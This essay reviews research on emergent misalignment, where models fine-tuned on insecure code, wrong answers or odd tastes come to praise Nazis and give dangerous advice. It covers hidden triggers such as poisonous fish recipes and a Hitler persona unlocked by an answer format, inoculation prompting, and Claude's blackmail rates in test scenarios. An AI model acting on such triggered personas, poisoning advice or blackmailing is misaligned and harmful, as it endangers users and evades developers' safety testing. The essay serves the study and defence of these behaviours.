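Bad conduct learned from narrow examples can also spread to unrelated situations. In early 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

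How often models gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one open coding model.

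Bad examples in subjects other than code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on any of these sets, but not after training on correct answers to the same questions. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. About 200 good examples were enough to restore a model trained on insecure code, at least on the standard questions.

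Harmless examples can also lead a model to give misaligned answers. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model then gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training it to express popular tastes did not have this effect.

### The same code for a class

Betley and others also ran a control in which the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a course on security. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause broad misalignment. It also mattered whether the assistant was deceiving the user or doing what they had asked. Similarly, an observer learns something different from a detour when they know the demonstrator is teaching.

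Later tests suggest that the control data can also cause misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the classroom examples. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when asked the same questions as material for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with 0.3%.

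Nadaf could not reproduce the control's benefit in the answers of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. Versions trained on deceptive insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for versions trained on the classroom examples. The deceptive examples did push the model slightly more toward misaligned answers in the first training step, but this difference had no visible effect on the trained models' answers.

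A model can also learn to misbehave only when an incidental feature of its training data is present. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which the 20% that involved fish contained a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary. Asked what to do if bored on a fishing trip, the model gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time, but it never did so when asked about a road trip. Fish has no bearing on whether poisoning people is acceptable, but it perfectly predicted which recipes in the training data were poisonous.

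Mixing bad examples with good ones can hide the problem in the same way. When 90% of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were helpful chats, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. Asking for answers as Python text raised this to 25%. A developer who tested only with ordinary questions would have thought the model was safe.

### Old bird names and a dictator's tastes

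In a follow-up late in 2025, *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley and others trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It then acted in other ways as though it were in the nineteenth century.

The names fit both a rule about birds and a rule about the date. Suppose a learner starts with a one-in-1,000 chance that the writer of the examples lived in the nineteenth century, and the same chance that the writer is modern but was instructed to use old names. Any other modern writer would use an old name one time in 100. After three old names, the first two possibilities are each about 50% likely. A thousand more old names would leave them equally likely, but an example that also mentioned a smartphone would show that the writer is modern.

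The same paper includes a set of examples that Dubiński and colleagues reused. In 90 of them, the assistant answers questions about itself to match Adolf Hitler's biography, for instance by naming Wagner as its favorite composer. The user asks for an unusual answer format in all 90, but not in the roughly 3,000 ordinary examples mixed in with them. GPT-4.1 trained on this mixture behaved normally unless someone asked for the format. When someone did, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions. Since a taste for Wagner is harmless, the harm came from what the answers suggested together.

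### A prompt that accounts for the unwanted feature

If a developer knows which feature of the examples is unwanted, a small change to the training prompts can keep the model from adopting it. Suppose the shop adds "Mention the rain" to every prompt it uses for fine-tuning. With that instruction, the model might already have a 90% chance of mentioning rain before training, so training does little to increase its general tendency to mention rain. The shop then leaves the instruction out when it deploys the model.

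This method is called *inoculation prompting*. Tan and colleagues developed it independently of Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025), and both groups published it in October 2025. Tan and colleagues tested it on a small Qwen model using the Spanish answers in capitals. The table shows how the model answered afterward when the prompt asked only for a concise, helpful reply.

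| Prompt used in training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| "You always respond in Spanish" | 75% | 0% |
| "You always speak in all-caps" | 0% | 96% |

With the neutral training prompt, the model learned both features together. Each inoculation prompt removed the feature it described and left the other, even though no example showed either feature alone. But the result depended on the test prompt. Without the request to be concise, the model inoculated against Spanish wrote English in capitals only 35% of the time.

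Wichers and colleagues tested a plainly incidental feature, whether a restaurant review mentions ambiance. They trained a Llama model to rate reviews, using examples in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings and the others never did. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Training prompts that described the link between ambiance and ratings recovered most of the accuracy the model otherwise lost. Prompts that instead described a link between ratings and food or shoe size did much worse.

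Tan and colleagues used the training prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to counter emergent misalignment. The prompt almost eliminated misaligned answers after training on insecure code, cheating at tasks or unpopular tastes. The models still wrote insecure code when given programming tasks, so the prompt had limited how far they generalized from the examples without preventing them from learning the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation cut misaligned behavior by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's large-scale reinforcement learning.

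*Teaching Claude Why* in effect uses the same principle in reverse. Kutasov and colleagues deleted the instruction that had produced the thoughtful refusals, so nothing in the prompt explained the refusals and the model had more to learn. They also report that good responses taught the model more when the training prompt told it to "stop at nothing" to achieve its goals.

### Side effects of inoculation

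The wording of the prompt matters in ways that are hard to predict. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on examples that praised users for correct math, the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" kept it from also agreeing with wrong answers. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. As a rough guide, the prompts that best elicited the unwanted behavior before training were usually the best at preventing it afterward. Inoculation made two of their six models more willing to misbehave on request.

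The unwanted behavior can come back when a later prompt resembles the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models on the Hitler examples with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, this nearly always prevented the model from calling itself Hitler. Repeating the prompt after training brought the name back in almost every answer, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought it back in some models. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and only close imitations of it brought the name back.

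*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts that restore a behavior most strongly produce internal states in the network most like those the inoculation prompt produces. Similarity between the prompts' texts predicted this less well.

Reasoning in the examples reduced this side effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they repeated the prompt in tests, 18.4% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned. When they instead trained it on wrong answers that another model had written after reasoning about the request, the figure fell to 3.1% with the reasoning included and 6.3% with it deleted. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on visible reasoning, so the reasons alone may not explain the results in *Teaching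 Claude Why*.

### Guessing the author or strengthening features

Nadaf describes two accounts of why training a model on insecure code should affect what it says about dictators. On the *inference* account, the model treats the examples as evidence about their author. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious, and a malicious author would also give bad advice. On the *accumulation* account, training strengthens whatever in the model helps reproduce the examples, and some of that also happens to control other behavior.

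The accumulation account easily explains Spanish in capitals, since no familiar kind of author writes that way. Praise for dictators is harder to explain because it appears nowhere in the insecure code. Training on that code can strengthen such praise only if the model already associates the two before fine-tuning, as the inference account predicts.

Wang and colleagues looked for patterns of activity that had increased in misaligned versions of GPT-4o and found one that matched text by or about toxic characters. Strengthening this pattern in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used a similar method on four open models and raised misalignment to as much as 62%. They traced the patterns to web texts about villains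 and domination.

To test the timing, Nadaf recorded the activity of Qwen2.5-14B before any fine-tuning as it processed identical responses, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. The difference gave him a pattern for recklessness. Blocking this pattern while the model trained on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking a random pattern left them at 27.5%. Adding the pattern to the untrained model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But blocking it also kept the model from learning the bad advice, so it may have done more than stop the advice from generalizing.

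Some of Anthropic's results also fit the inference account. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were inferring how that character would act. Training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Other findings fit poorly with the idea that the model draws sensible conclusions about an author. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers from a model instructed to love owls, which made GPT-4.1 more likely to name the owl as its favorite animal. A training prompt about loving owls prevented this, and so did one about hating owls, but one about loving birds did not. The word "owl" apparently mattered more than any explanation of the author's tastes. The return of the Hitler persona after an instruction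 to avoid unexpected characters suggests the same. In support of the idea, Tan and colleagues found that a prompt worded much like an effective one did not protect the model at all if it did not mention errors in the code.

How far a lesson spreads also depends on which layers of the network training can change. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe medical advice and other bad examples. When training could change every layer, the rate of unsafe medical answers closely predicted the rate of unsafe answers about home repairs. The home repair rate rose more slowly relative to the medical rate when training changed only the last three layers than when it changed only the first three. By the slopes they measured, if unsafe medical answers rose from 50% to 84%, unsafe repair answers would rise from 16% to about 36% with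 training on the first three layers, and to about 26% with training on the last three.

The examples were the same in both cases, so what they imply about an author alone cannot determine how far the lesson spreads. Excessive flattery spread about equally whichever layers the researchers trained. This counts against defending the inference account by arguing that the last layers come too late to change the model's idea of the author.

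Nadaf proposes another test, spreading a fixed amount of bad advice over more subjects. If the model is inferring an author, bad advice about four subjects is better evidence of a bad character than the same amount about one, so misalignment should rise. If training only strengthens habits, each habit gets less practice. The four-subject mixture produced misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for single subjects, but the difference was not statistically reliable. A more sensitive measure based on probabilities showed a small effect in the direction expected if the model infers an author.

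The classroom control can't distinguish between these explanations, because asking for insecure code for a class both gives the assistant an innocent reason to write it and makes the code less surprising, which leaves training less to change. A better experiment would use two requests that make the code equally probable, one from a teacher and one from a user who wants to break into a neighbor's computer. If only surprise matters, both requests should limit broad misalignment equally well. But if the model is learning what kind of assistant would write the code, it should become more broadly misaligned when trained on the second request.
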